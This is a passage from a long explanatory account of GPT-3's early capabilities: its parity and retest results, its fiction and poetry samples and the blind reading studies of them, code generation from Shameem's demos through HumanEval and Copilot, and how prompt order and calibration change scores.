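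The proof concerns increasingly long strings, so it doesn't explain why GPT-3 failed on short ones. Nor does it rule out parity for every transformer, because Chiang and Cholak also found three ways to overcome the limitation. Theorists are still studying whether transformers can express the task at all, for instance in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026). Even if some transformer can express it, GPT-3 may never have learned it.

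Branwen's result shows only that GPT-3 couldn't determine parity from examples in a single step. He suggested in an update to his LessWrong reply that GPT-3 might manage it by writing out a series of steps, which he described as "somewhat cheating". Another user invented a notation for working through the digits in pairs and reported that GPT-3 almost got it right.

### Retests on a changed model

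A later success with the same prompt doesn't necessarily show that the original model had the ability, because OpenAI changed the models behind its service. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes how this misled Gary Smith, an economist who had written sceptically about AI. In January 2022 Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed and got contradictory answers. In March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times.

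Smith also retried some of Marcus and Davis's prompts. GPT-3 now wrote that the cigarette made the lemonade taste even worse. Another prompt asked how to get a dining table into the living room. GPT-3 suggested serving dinner in the dining room instead, which Smith considered sensible. He had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors and concluded that they were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand.

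OpenAI denied this, and Smith later said he had been mistaken. The contractors had produced data for training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better. A switch to this version would explain much of the improvement, though the blog post doesn't establish the cause. Smith had also noticed that some answers improved overnight and took this as evidence of the contractors' work, but random sampling could explain it. When a reader repeatedly asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, most answers recommended the match, but one said that either would do.

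The comparison with 2020 also exaggerated the improvement. Smith compared the new completions with the failures in Marcus and Davis's article, but for both prompts the original GPT-3 had already produced an acceptable completion at the other setting.

The same confusion affected a dispute about whether larger models would overcome such failures. Scott Alexander, who gave his side in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), had pointed out that later models fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but that it was less clear whether InstructGPT was better than GPT-3. He accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

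Increasing a model's size and training it further on human feedback are different changes, so an improvement from one isn't evidence about the other. Testing whether a better prompt would have prevented the 2020 GPT-3's failures requires running the old and new prompts on that model, with the same settings and several samples of each.

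## Fiction, poetry and parody

A request for a poem, unlike a sum or a factual question, has no correct answer to check the output against. Users who praised GPT-3's writing relied on samples they had usually chosen themselves. OpenAI's paper includes one large test of longer generated texts in which nobody selected the texts for quality.

### News articles without a byline

OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the website Newser and had it write a new article for each. The prompt included three earlier news articles to establish the format. GPT-3 generated five versions for every title, and a program kept the one closest in length to the real article, about 200 words. About 80 participants in the United States then read one article per title, the real one for about half the titles and a generated one for the rest, and judged whether a person or a machine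 had written each.

Participants were right 52 percent of the time, excluding answers of "I don't know". The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 49 to 54, so they may have been guessing. They were right 86 percent of the time when a deliberately bad model had written the articles. Articles of about 500 words gave nearly the same results. Accuracy varied a lot between individual articles. Only 12 percent of judgements were right for a generated story about a split in the United Methodist Church, compared with 61 percent for one about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo.

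GPT-3's ordinary output, not just its best, could pass for short news articles. But participants judged whether a person or a machine wrote an article, not how good it was. News is also easier to imitate than parody or poetry, because it follows a familiar pattern and a reader who doesn't know the event can't spot an invented detail.

### What Branwen got GPT-3 to write

Branwen called GPT-3's samples "creative, witty, deep, meta, and often beautiful". To get literary parodies, he wrote the first two or three sentences of one himself, which stopped the model from drifting into book reviews. The results included *Harry Potter* in the style of many authors, such as a Jane Austen version in which "a broken Harry is in want of a book".

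He also reported good results with satirical dictionary entries, science fiction, and new poems in the styles of well-known poets. His favourite project was based on a story by Stanislaw Lem about a machine that writes poetry. Even successful prompts could produce off-topic text. When he asked for classic poems as reimagined by an AI, GPT-3 wrote the poems and then added explanations of neural networks and remarks attributed to Gary Marcus on why such networks could never be creative.

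Branwen found GPT-3 weak at rhyme and at puns that depend on sound. He blamed BPE, since nothing in a token shows how a word is pronounced. Sabeti's poem about Elon Musk in the style of Dr. Seuss, which Literary Hub's *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems* reprinted, pairs "Musk" with "such" and "cool" with "soon". Branwen tried spelling out the sounds in a phonetic alphabet, but this didn't improve the results the way spaces had with anagrams. He reports that other API users tried hard to make GPT-3 rhyme and also failed, except with common rhymes it had memorised.

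GPT-3's epigrams and proverbs were also poor. Branwen's explanation is that people have picked the good ones from long lists over decades or centuries, while GPT-3 had to write each one on the first try. GPT-3 tended to reproduce the original lines of "Jabberwocky" and other very famous poems.

It can also be hard to tell which words GPT-3 wrote. Branwen prints his own words in bold, but the bold disappears when someone copies the text. Literary Hub credits GPT-3 with a Hemingway parody that begins on a cold day in Privet Drive and continues "A child cried. Harry felt nothing." Branwen may well have written those sentences himself to start the series.

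### One good poem in five

Branwen judged quality by how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. With a version of GPT-2 he had fine-tuned on poetry, he read 50 to 100 poems for each one he selected. With GPT-3 he needed about five, or perhaps only three, once he had a prompt that worked.

If a share p of the poems is good enough, the chance of finding at least one in n draws is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

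If one poem in five is good, five draws have a 67 percent chance of including at least one good poem. The table gives this chance, in percent, for Branwen's other estimates and for more draws.

| Share worth showing | 5 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (GPT-3) | 87 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 1 in 5 (GPT-3) | 67 | 99 | over 99 |
| 1 in 50 (GPT-2) | 10 | 33 | 87 |
| 1 in 100 (GPT-2) | 5 | 18 | 63 |

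Someone who sees only the chosen poem can't tell which row it came from. A GPT-2 user who generated 100 poems would probably have found one worth posting too. A good sample shows that the model can produce such a poem, but readers also need to know how many were rejected to judge how often it does.

Branwen's numbers are impressions rather than counts, and they are hard to reconcile. Elsewhere he guesses that his published samples are roughly the best of two, but if one poem in five were good, two draws would include a good one only 36 percent of the time. He was also the only judge and always knew which model had written the poem. Still, only a large change in his standards could explain the tenfold difference between one in 50 and one in five, so the improvement over GPT-2 was probably real.

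Selection within a single text is easier to overlook. When Branwen disliked part of a completion, he deleted that section and had GPT-3 write it again. If a piece had four sections and he kept half the versions he saw of each, every word of the finished piece would be GPT-3's, but without his selection the model would write an acceptable piece only once in 16 tries.

### Sabeti's unselected stories

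Sabeti's comparison of four opening lines, in *GPT-3*, avoids most of these problems because he printed the first five stories from each prompt. The difference he describes is clear in some of them. In one of the "award winning" stories, a crowd gathers around a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one attributed to fanfiction.net, children find something in the dirt and run home to tell their parents. The parents call some scientists, who identify the creatures as cockroaches.

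The groups also overlap in quality. One fan fiction sample is a competent opening about a hungry hunter with a can of beans who hears something squelching towards him, while one award-winning sample includes a sentence about death that doesn't quite make sense.

A blind reading would have been a simple way to check Sabeti's ranking. Someone else could have shuffled the five award-winning stories with the five from fanfiction.net and asked a reader to pick out the award winners. There are 252 ways to choose five stories out of ten, so a reader guessing at random would have had a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right.

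### Who wrote "Barry"?

*AI Fan Fiction* describes how Sabeti produced a longer story using a script that showed him 12 possible continuations at a time, each a few lines long. He picked one, the script added it to the text, and GPT-3 generated 12 more. If he liked none of them, he asked for a new set. Apart from the prompt, he didn't write or edit any of the text.

The result was "Barry", a story in the style of the comic fantasy writer Terry Pratchett. Death comes for a man who says he died of cold in a summer flood and caught pneumonia from the water. The man turns out to have started the flood to meet Death. He takes over Death's job, names himself Barry, and the two walk off in the rain to have some fun.

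GPT-3 wrote the jokes, including Death's question "HOW CAN WATER HAVE PNEUMONIA?", but much of the plot came from Sabeti's choices. He found the model better at coming up with the next event than at building an overall plot, and he wanted to reach an ending before the story outgrew the context window. Towards the end he went through 60 to 120 suggestions for each decision. If the suggestions could be ranked by how well they suited his plan, the best of 12 would on average beat about 92 percent of what GPT-3 might write at that point, and the best of 120 would beat about 99 percent.

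Nobody can tell whether GPT-3 or Sabeti was responsible for some features of the story. Pratchett's Death speaks in capital letters. When the man becomes the new Death, he mostly speaks in capitals, and the old Death starts speaking normally. GPT-3 may have linked the capitals to the job. Or it may have used them at random while Sabeti, who knew the books, rejected the suggestions that got them wrong. The rejected suggestions would show which happened, but he didn't publish them.

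The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, describes art as the result of many choices. Chiang roughly estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices and that a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred, which leaves the model to fill in the rest. By this measure, Sabeti contributed far more to "Barry" than its short prompt suggests, because he made another choice every few lines. But he could choose only from what GPT-3 offered, and he says its output often came close to what he wanted without getting there.

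### A fiction writer and the players of AI Dungeon

CJW, a published fiction author, hoped to use GPT-3 as a successor to the cut-up technique, in which writers such as William S. Burroughs rearranged pieces of existing text. CJW found it technically impressive but "kinda boring". It could produce a neat two-sentence horror story from a single example, but its prose in longer narratives was functional and never surprising.

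CJW wanted to load an author's complete works so that GPT-3 could pick up the style, and complained that the context window was too small. A 90,000-word novel is more than 60 times as long as the window. A few paragraphs can establish a genre, but they leave out most of what distinguishes one novelist from another.

The other complaint was about OpenAI's filters, which flagged a horror story because it mentioned killing. Even an ordinary word like "high" could set them off. After an update during the week of the experiments, the filters became stricter and the poetry seemed to get worse. CJW tried only a few prompts, so the dull prose may partly reflect the prompts. The filters also restricted what a writer could do with the model, however good its prose was.

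AI Dungeon's players contributed more to their stories than Sabeti did to his, because they wrote the hero's actions themselves. A good scene might owe as much to the player's setup as to the model's reply. Players also had to work against the game's extra training on adventure stories. According to Branwen, a user who examined those stories in May 2021 found them badly written, with a lot of objectionable material. Branwen thinks this explains why characters such as "Count Grey" kept appearing in unrelated stories, and why players got better prose after a careful, descriptive opening. Samples from the game could therefore understate how well GPT-3 could write.

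### GPT-3's stories in blind tests

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) reported the first careful test of GPT-3's fiction with ordinary readers. The researchers collected 50 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum, all beginning "Once upon a time". They then gave Davinci three human stories as examples and had it write another 50 with the same opening. They didn't select for quality and replaced only two of Davinci's stories, which had copied an example almost completely. They cut every story off soon after 100 words.

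Each of 130 people then judged whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages, and they were right 48 percent of the time. Another 130 people did the same with stories from GPT-2 and were right 62 percent of the time. Readers of the GPT-3 set guessed "human" more often than "machine". Across stories, news and recipes, they explained their judgements mainly by spelling, grammar and style, but disagreed on whether errors suggested a person or a machine. A new group that first practised on three passages with explanations was 8.6 percentage points more accurate on stories, though the difference for stories alone could have been due to chance.

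This is strong evidence that GPT-3 could write a convincing opening without a person choosing among its outputs, but much weaker evidence about literary quality. The human stories were unfiltered posts by amateurs, and 100-word passages are too short to reveal the trouble with plot that Sabeti noticed. The test also didn't include prompts as carefully written as Branwen's.

In *The Next Chapter* (2023), crowd workers rated GPT-3's stories as good as human ones on one dataset and better on two others. On one of these two, the researchers had cut the human stories to their first ten sentences, so some probably stopped before anything was resolved. On the other, which used CNN news stories, GPT-3 seemed to have copied details from real reports. Researchers also trimmed the human stories for *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), because readers might otherwise have taken length as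 a sign of quality.

These studies make Branwen's estimate of one in three to five more believable, because readers found little wrong with short pieces that nobody had selected. None of the studies tested his samples, so they don't show whether his parodies were as good as he thought.

### How readers judge machine fiction now

Recent models do well in blind tests, the newest of which measure readers' preferences as well as their ability to detect AI writing. In the first experiment of *Bot or not*, published in a journal in August 2026, 1,498 adults read either a human story or one by an AI. They rated the AI stories higher in quality and found them more absorbing. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that readers couldn't tell the AI stories from the human ones.

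According to the Beijing News (新京报, 2026), the study used only three human stories and three AI versions based on them. The large number of readers makes each story's average rating precise, but three different human stories might have done better or worse. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence got a similar result with eight stories of about 350 words, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Award-winning authors wrote the human stories, but the readers were visitors to his blog who chose to take part.

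Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story also affect how they judge it. In *Bot or not*, people rated a story higher when they thought a person had written it, whoever the real author was. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports the same effect across sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Messingschlager and Appel, in which readers found contemporary stories less absorbing when a label named an AI as the author. The effect was smaller for science fiction. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on short fiction, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the size it observed. Ratings averaged 4.72 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label, and with only about 250 readers in three groups, the standard error of that difference is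 about 0.2, as large as the difference itself.

This makes suspicion harmful to writers. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) discusses an article suggesting that an AI probably helped write a story that won the Caine Prize, an award for African writing. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) mentions authors who lost publishing deals after similar accusations. Good ratings in blind tests haven't led to better sales so far. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published books in which those with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies. Buyers may have noticed the signs, or the people who publish such books may put less work into them.

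Most of these results come from general readers, and experts can judge differently. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) found that ratings of very short Spanish fiction depended significantly on readers' expertise and reading habits. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared general readers with readers who had graduate training in creative writing. Both groups saw paired excerpts in the style of a known author, one by an expert human writer and one by an AI, without knowing which was which.

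The trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts when the AI had only a prompt with the same instructions as the human writers, but they preferred the AI's excerpts when the researchers had fine-tuned it on the author's complete works. That is close to what CJW had wanted from GPT-3 but couldn't fit into a prompt.

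## Program code and web page layouts

A user can check code, unlike fiction, by running it. Because OpenAI's paper had no scores for programming, most people first learned from demonstrations that spread on Twitter in July 2020 that GPT-3 could write code. A year later, OpenAI published a programming test and reported that GPT-3 scored zero on it.

### Shameem's layout generator

Sharif Shameem, a programmer, got access to GPT-3 by asking for it on Twitter, where OpenAI co-founder and chief technology officer Greg Brockman replied within hours. In Latent Space's interview *The AI Founder Gene*, Shameem recalls that when he typed the first line of a JavaScript function, GPT-3 wrote the rest and the code ran. He then tried harder requests and found that GPT-3 failed when he couldn't fit all the logic of a function into one sentence.

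At first he copied each completion into an editor, ran it and reloaded a web page to see the result. He then built a page that did everything in one place: he typed a description, GPT-3 wrote the code and the browser displayed it. The code was JSX, which puts HTML-like tags inside JavaScript and which programmers use with React, a library for building web pages. His prompt contained a few descriptions, each followed by the JSX for it, and ended with a new description. With invented examples, such a prompt looks like this:

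```
description: a red button that says Stop
code: <button style={{backgroundColor: 'red'}}>Stop</button>

description: a large heading that says Welcome
code: <h1>Welcome</h1>

description: five buttons, each with a random colour
code:
```

In one of his own requests, Shameem asked for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number between 1 and 10. In another, which Business Insider describes, he asked for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and got a copy of Google's home page. On 17 July he announced that he had built a working React app the same way. His apps were small. One raised or lowered a balance, and another kept a simple to-do list.

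Business Insider also reports that Shameem trained GPT-3 on code from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. This is probably wrong for the July demonstrations, since the API didn't yet let users train a model.

Shameem's first demonstration was a 30-second recording, and he gave no success rate. Branwen wrote that the code would often work or need relatively minor fixes. Someone who could read JSX had to make those fixes. *16 Minutes on the News #37*, a podcast episode from the investment firm a16z, warned that the GPT-3 samples then in circulation were "all cherry-picked examples". Shameem thought his demonstration spread partly because watching a page appear is more interesting than looking at a screenshot of code.

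### Why a description could lead to code

GPT-3 learned mostly from web pages, and many of these, such as tutorials, manuals and answers on programming forums, describe a piece of code in ordinary English just before showing it. Code was therefore a probable continuation of Shameem's prompts, and the solved pairs made JSX more likely than other languages. The rules of a formal notation also leave the model fewer ways to go wrong than it has in prose. For example, once it has opened a tag, it will almost certainly close it.

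For common notations, the examples in a prompt may have done little more than indicate the task. The API user Harland Duman got GPT-3 to write CSS, which controls the appearance of web pages, without any examples. Duman also found that GPT-3 had learned the commands of git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and could apparently translate between them and English.

A model that can write code from a description may not be able to describe existing code well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) studied Codex, the code-writing model that OpenAI developed from GPT-3. Codex could write a function from a docstring, the description that Python programmers put at the start of a function, because code usually follows docstrings. Getting a docstring from finished code was hard for the same reason, so the researchers trained a separate model on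 text in which the docstring came last.

Other users built translators from English into regular expressions (patterns for searching text), SQL (a database query language) and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics). Branwen lists them without success rates. Mistakes are easier to notice in LaTeX than in SQL, because a wrong formula is visible once it is typeset, while a query can run without an error and return the wrong total. For example, if a user asks how many customers bought something in March and the query counts orders, it counts anyone who ordered twice as two customers.

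### Singer's design plugin

After seeing Shameem's demonstrations, Jordan Singer adapted his older plugin, which drew simple shapes on request in design software. In that plugin, a language service turned requests such as "draw a red circle 500px" into JSON, and the plugin drew the shape. On 18 July he posted "Designer", a plugin for the design program Figma, in which he replaced the language service with GPT-3 so that a single request could describe a whole screen.

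In his newsletter, *I build my ideas* (2020), Singer says the prompt contained two examples, each pairing a description of an app with JSON. He prints a description of a bar with a camera icon, the title "Photos" and a message icon, above a feed of photos with icons for liking and commenting. The JSON lists these items in the same order, without sizes, positions or colours.

The plugin itself drew the outline of a phone, arranged the items, and fetched a sample photo and the icons from online collections. Singer said on Twitter that more was happening in the plugin's own logic "than I'd like to admit" (jsngr, 2020). He adds in the newsletter that the plugin made assumptions that suited the photo app and left little room for error.

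The JSON in the newsletter is also missing a quotation mark after "title", so a standard JSON reader would reject all of it. Singer may have introduced the error when he copied the JSON. If GPT-3 made the error, he or the plugin had to fix it before anything could appear on the screen.

Singer had made up this layout notation himself, so GPT-3 must have learned its structure from the two examples. This is in-context learning, but the task was easy because nearly every phrase in the description becomes one entry in the JSON. The result is weak evidence that GPT-3 could design a screen. Singer cautioned in the newsletter, "Not every example is gonna work".

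Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* lists similar projects. Harley Turan generated React components from variable names, and Sonny Lazuardi built a component generator into Figma. Since several people got usable React code with their own prompts, Shameem's results were unlikely to be a fluke, but the success rate can't be calculated because the list includes only successes.

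### GPT-3 and Codex on HumanEval

Chen and colleagues measured success rates with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where people post solutions to existing exercises. Each prompt gives the start of a Python function and its docstring, as in this invented example:

```
def double_all(numbers):
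    """Return the list with every number doubled.
    >>> double_all([1, 4])
    [2, 8]
    """
```

The model writes the rest of the function. A program then runs the function on an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and it counts as correct only if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues decided against BLEU, the word-matching score used for translation, after finding that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

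They generated 200 programs for each problem and reported a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n programs pass the tests, this chance is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The published score is the average over all problems. For a problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts, pass@1 is 0.5 percent and pass@100 is 50 percent.

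| Model | Weights | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models of GPT-Neo's sizes | up to about 2.7 billion | near 0 | near 0 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8 | 72.3 |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-3's score as 0 percent, but in the chart of these results, the model that solves nothing has 12 billion weights, the same number as the largest Codex model. Davinci, the full GPT-3, had nearly 15 times as many. So the zero may not be Davinci's score, and Davinci might have solved a few of the problems. A high score would still be surprising, because the smaller GPT models hardly improved with size.

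The same paper reports that OpenAI found in an early investigation that GPT-3 could write simple programs from Python docstrings. Chen and colleagues call this ability rudimentary and don't say how simple the programs were. The two findings are compatible if those programs were easier to write than the ones HumanEval requires.

Other success rates from the time are much higher, but harder to interpret. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, says its staff collected a set of self-contained problems after OpenAI gave them the API (GitHub 2023). The model solved about half of them at first and soon more than 90 percent. But OpenAI was also sending GitHub new models trained on code, and GitHub doesn't say which one solved half. If it was GPT-3, the problems must have been much easier than HumanEval's or marked more leniently.

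The founder of SourceAI, a French start-up that used GPT-3 to write code, told The Batch that 80 to 90 percent of the generated code worked as intended. He was selling the product, and the figure depends on what customers asked for and who judged whether the code worked.

### Why a layout could work when a function failed

Much of the difference comes from how hard the tasks are. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems with the chance that the largest Codex model would solve each in one attempt: 90 percent for adding one to every number in a list, 17 percent for adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5 percent for undoing a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

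They also built problems by chaining simple operations, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional operation divided Codex's success rate by two or three. At that rate, a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time with one operation would succeed only 2 to 8 percent of the time with four. Shameem had noticed a similar limit when GPT-3 failed at functions that he couldn't describe in a sentence. Most layouts don't have this problem because their parts hardly depend on one another, so if one of five buttons comes out wrong, the other four still look right.

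Viewers also accept many versions of a layout, and they may not notice a mistake. Suppose the code for Shameem's buttons chose numbers from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, an easy mistake. All five buttons would show an acceptable number 59 percent of the time, so a short recording would probably look fine. A test that ran the code a few hundred times would almost certainly find the error.

A user can also try again or correct a line. The largest Codex model's score rose from 28.8 to 72.3 percent when tests were used to select a correct program from 100 attempts. Selection can't help if every attempt fails, and the smaller GPT models stayed near zero even with 100 attempts.

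Part of the difference may come from the prompts. Shameem's included solved examples, while a HumanEval prompt has only the docstring, sometimes with a few sample results. GPT-3's tokens also represent Python's indentation inefficiently. Codex has extra tokens for runs of spaces, so it can represent code with about 30 percent fewer tokens.

But a better prompt alone is unlikely to have closed the gap. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were also base models, and EleutherAI had trained them on a collection of text that was 8 percent code from GitHub. They solved some of the HumanEval problems that GPT models of similar size almost never solved. Training on more code evidently helped a great deal, although part of the benefit may have come from familiarity with docstrings.

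### From the demonstrations to Copilot

OpenAI started working on code generation before outsiders could use GPT-3. In May 2020, at Microsoft's Build developer conference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed a model writing code from English instructions. VentureBeat (2020) called the demonstration incredible but "not terribly practical". According to WIRED, the model had extra training on code from GitHub. Also in May 2020, Chen and colleagues collected the training data for Codex from 54 million public code repositories. Shameem's first demonstration came about two months later.

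Datamation's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI That Creates Offspring* reports that Altman named writing code from a description as one of the things OpenAI hadn't initially expected either. Greg Brockman said in 2021 that OpenAI didn't intend to teach GPT-3 to help with code when it first trained the model. After people had experimented with GPT-3 for a few months, he contacted Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive.

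This order of events suggests that users' experiments encouraged the partnership with GitHub. But those experiments can't have prompted OpenAI's first training on code, and Chen and colleagues trace the idea for Codex to the company's own early tests of GPT-3.

GitHub's engineers had raised the idea of automatic programming about every six months and rejected it each time as too difficult, but they changed their minds after trying GPT-3. AI Engineer, summarising a talk by GitHub's Mario Rodriguez, traces the resulting product, Copilot, partly to an internal paper from August 2020 called *An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?* The engineers first built a chatbot that answered programming questions, then dropped it after trying suggestions directly in the code editor. GitHub released a preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021.

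GPT-3's ability to write simple programs gave OpenAI a reason to build Codex, a specialised model, but Codex owed its skill mainly to further training on 100 billion tokens of code. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from GPT-3 gave no better results than starting from an untrained model, and only made the training faster.

Copilot still depended on prompt programming, but its software now did this for the user. John Berryman, a researcher on the team, described the job as writing a "pseudo-document" that leads the model to a useful completion. Early versions sometimes suggested Python code at the top of a new file in a C# project. The team added a line naming the language to the prompt, then found that including the file's path worked much better. A name like "connectiondatabase.py" indicates the language and suggests that the code will connect to a database. Later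 the software added similar passages from the programmer's other open files, and users accepted more of the suggestions.

Tests of Codex also measured an effect of careless prompts, which Branwen had warned about. When the code in a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of. This happened even when the prompt included instructions to write correct code, and the effect grew with model size.

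Microsoft's *From conversation to code* announced that Power Apps, a tool for people with little programming experience, would use GPT-3 to turn plain English into formulas. The user receives a list of formulas and picks one, much as API users had picked among completions.

OpenAI reused the name Codex in 2025 for an agent that carries out programming tasks on its own. As of late 2026, such agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

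## How much a score depends on the prompt

Most of the users' findings came from comparing two or three prompts written by hand. In 2021, several research groups ran GPT-3 on many prompts for the same task and measured how much its scores varied. The variation was large enough to cast doubt on any single score reported by users or OpenAI.

### The same examples in a different order

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 label film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, a task where guessing gets about half right. They kept the layout of the prompt fixed, drew ten sets of four labeled reviews to use as examples, and put each set into all 24 possible orders. For the smallest GPT-3 model in the API, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3 to 93.4 percent. In a prompt with two labeled reviews, one order gave 88.5 percent accuracy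 and the reverse order gave 51.3 percent.

Zhao and colleagues assumed this model had 2.7 billion weights. It was probably smaller, since EleutherAI's comparisons suggest that researchers also overestimated the sizes of Babbage and Curie.

Accuracy still varied a lot when the prompt contained 16 examples, and adding a first example could lower it. On DBPedia, which asks for the topic of a short text, the small model's average fell from 36.0 percent with no examples to 25.9 percent with one. The researchers also wrote 14 more prompt layouts for the film reviews. Some did better than others on average, but with every layout the score depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained.

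OpenAI's published scores depend less on luck in the choice of examples, because Brown and colleagues drew new examples for every test item. If half of all selections led to 93 percent accuracy and half to 54, they would have reported about 74 percent. A user who writes ten examples and keeps them has only one selection, which may be very good or very bad.

### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the variation to three biases in GPT-3, including a tendency to favour labels that were frequent in the prompt and a tendency to favour those near the end. The second could outweigh the first. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the small model labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. On questions of fact, half of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only a quarter of the correct answers were among those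 four.

The third bias was towards words common in the training text. DBPedia has 14 equally frequent topics, but GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

These biases often shifted the model's probabilities without destroying the information in them. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews, including many negative ones, a high probability of being positive. Counting every review above 50 percent as positive therefore produced many errors. With a cutoff of 68 percent, the same model and prompt would have been right 94 percent of the time.

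### Calibration

Finding the best cutoff takes labelled reviews, which a user with four examples doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues instead measured the bias by replacing the review with text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50 percent. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 percent.

Their correction, contextual calibration, has the general form

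q = softmax(Wp + b),

where p lists the probabilities of the labels and q the corrected ones. They set b to zero and made W a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_cf, where p_cf is a label's probability for the content-free text. Softmax turns the results into probabilities without changing their ranking, so the rule amounts to dividing and choosing the label with the larger result:

score(label) = P(label | examples, review) / P(label | examples, "N/A").

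Suppose that GPT-3 gives a new review 58 percent for "Positive" and 42 percent for "Negative". The answer is "Positive" without the correction, but dividing gives "Positive" 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and "Negative" 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the corrected answer is "Negative". The correction raises the cutoff for "Positive" from 50 to 61.8 percent.

OpenAI had used a similar division on three datasets. Zhao and colleagues kept the solved examples in the prompt when they measured the divisor, so their correction also removes bias that the examples introduce.

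The table gives average accuracy with four examples, in percent, and the standard deviation over five random sets of examples.

| Task | Model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | smallest | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | full | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| News topics (AGNews) | full | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| Whether a passage implies a claim (CB) | full | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
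| Facts (LAMA) | full | 62.0 ± 2.4 | 61.8 ± 2.9 |

The full model's scores were fairly steady on film reviews but varied widely on CB, so using a larger model didn't remove the problem. Scores on news topics rose 25 points without any new examples or change in the weights. An uncorrected score could therefore badly understate GPT-3's abilities.

The method depends on finding text that has no content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a failure on tasks that compare two pieces of text. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model should prefer the label for a match, but the correction treats this preference as bias. Word in Context, which compares the senses of a word, is one of the tasks affected.

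### Orders that work for one model only

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-3 and found no rule that would identify good orders of examples in advance. One order scored 88.7 percent on film reviews with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 percent with the next size down. Calibration raised the scores of the largest GPT-2 but left a wide spread between orders.

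The bias towards recent labels can't be the whole explanation, because the same patterns of labels didn't fail everywhere, as they should have if models simply repeated the last label. Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.05 between the rankings of the 24 orders on the full GPT-3 and on the small one. But the full model's scores on film reviews varied by only 0.6 points, so its ranking of the orders may be mostly noise, which makes the low correlation weaker evidence than it looks.

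Bad orders did have a symptom in common, which was that the model gave nearly every input the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose orders without labelled data. They had the model continue each of the 24 prompts with new inputs of its own, pooled these inputs and threw away the labels it had written. They then labelled the pool with every order and computed the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

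where p(v) is the share of inputs that received label v. An order that calls 90 percent of the reviews positive has an entropy of 0.33, and one that splits them evenly has 0.69. The researchers kept the four orders with the highest values.

This improved accuracy by a relative 13 percent on average across eleven tasks and all model sizes. The full GPT-3 gained less. Its accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences rose from 71.2 to 76.3 percent, while choosing the orders with labelled answers would have given 81.1. On two other tasks its accuracy fell by about a point. The method also treats an even split between labels as a good sign, which is wrong if most of the real inputs have the same label. *Order Matters* (2025) again reports that order has a significant effect and that universally good orders are hard to identify.

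### Few-shot prompts chosen with many examples

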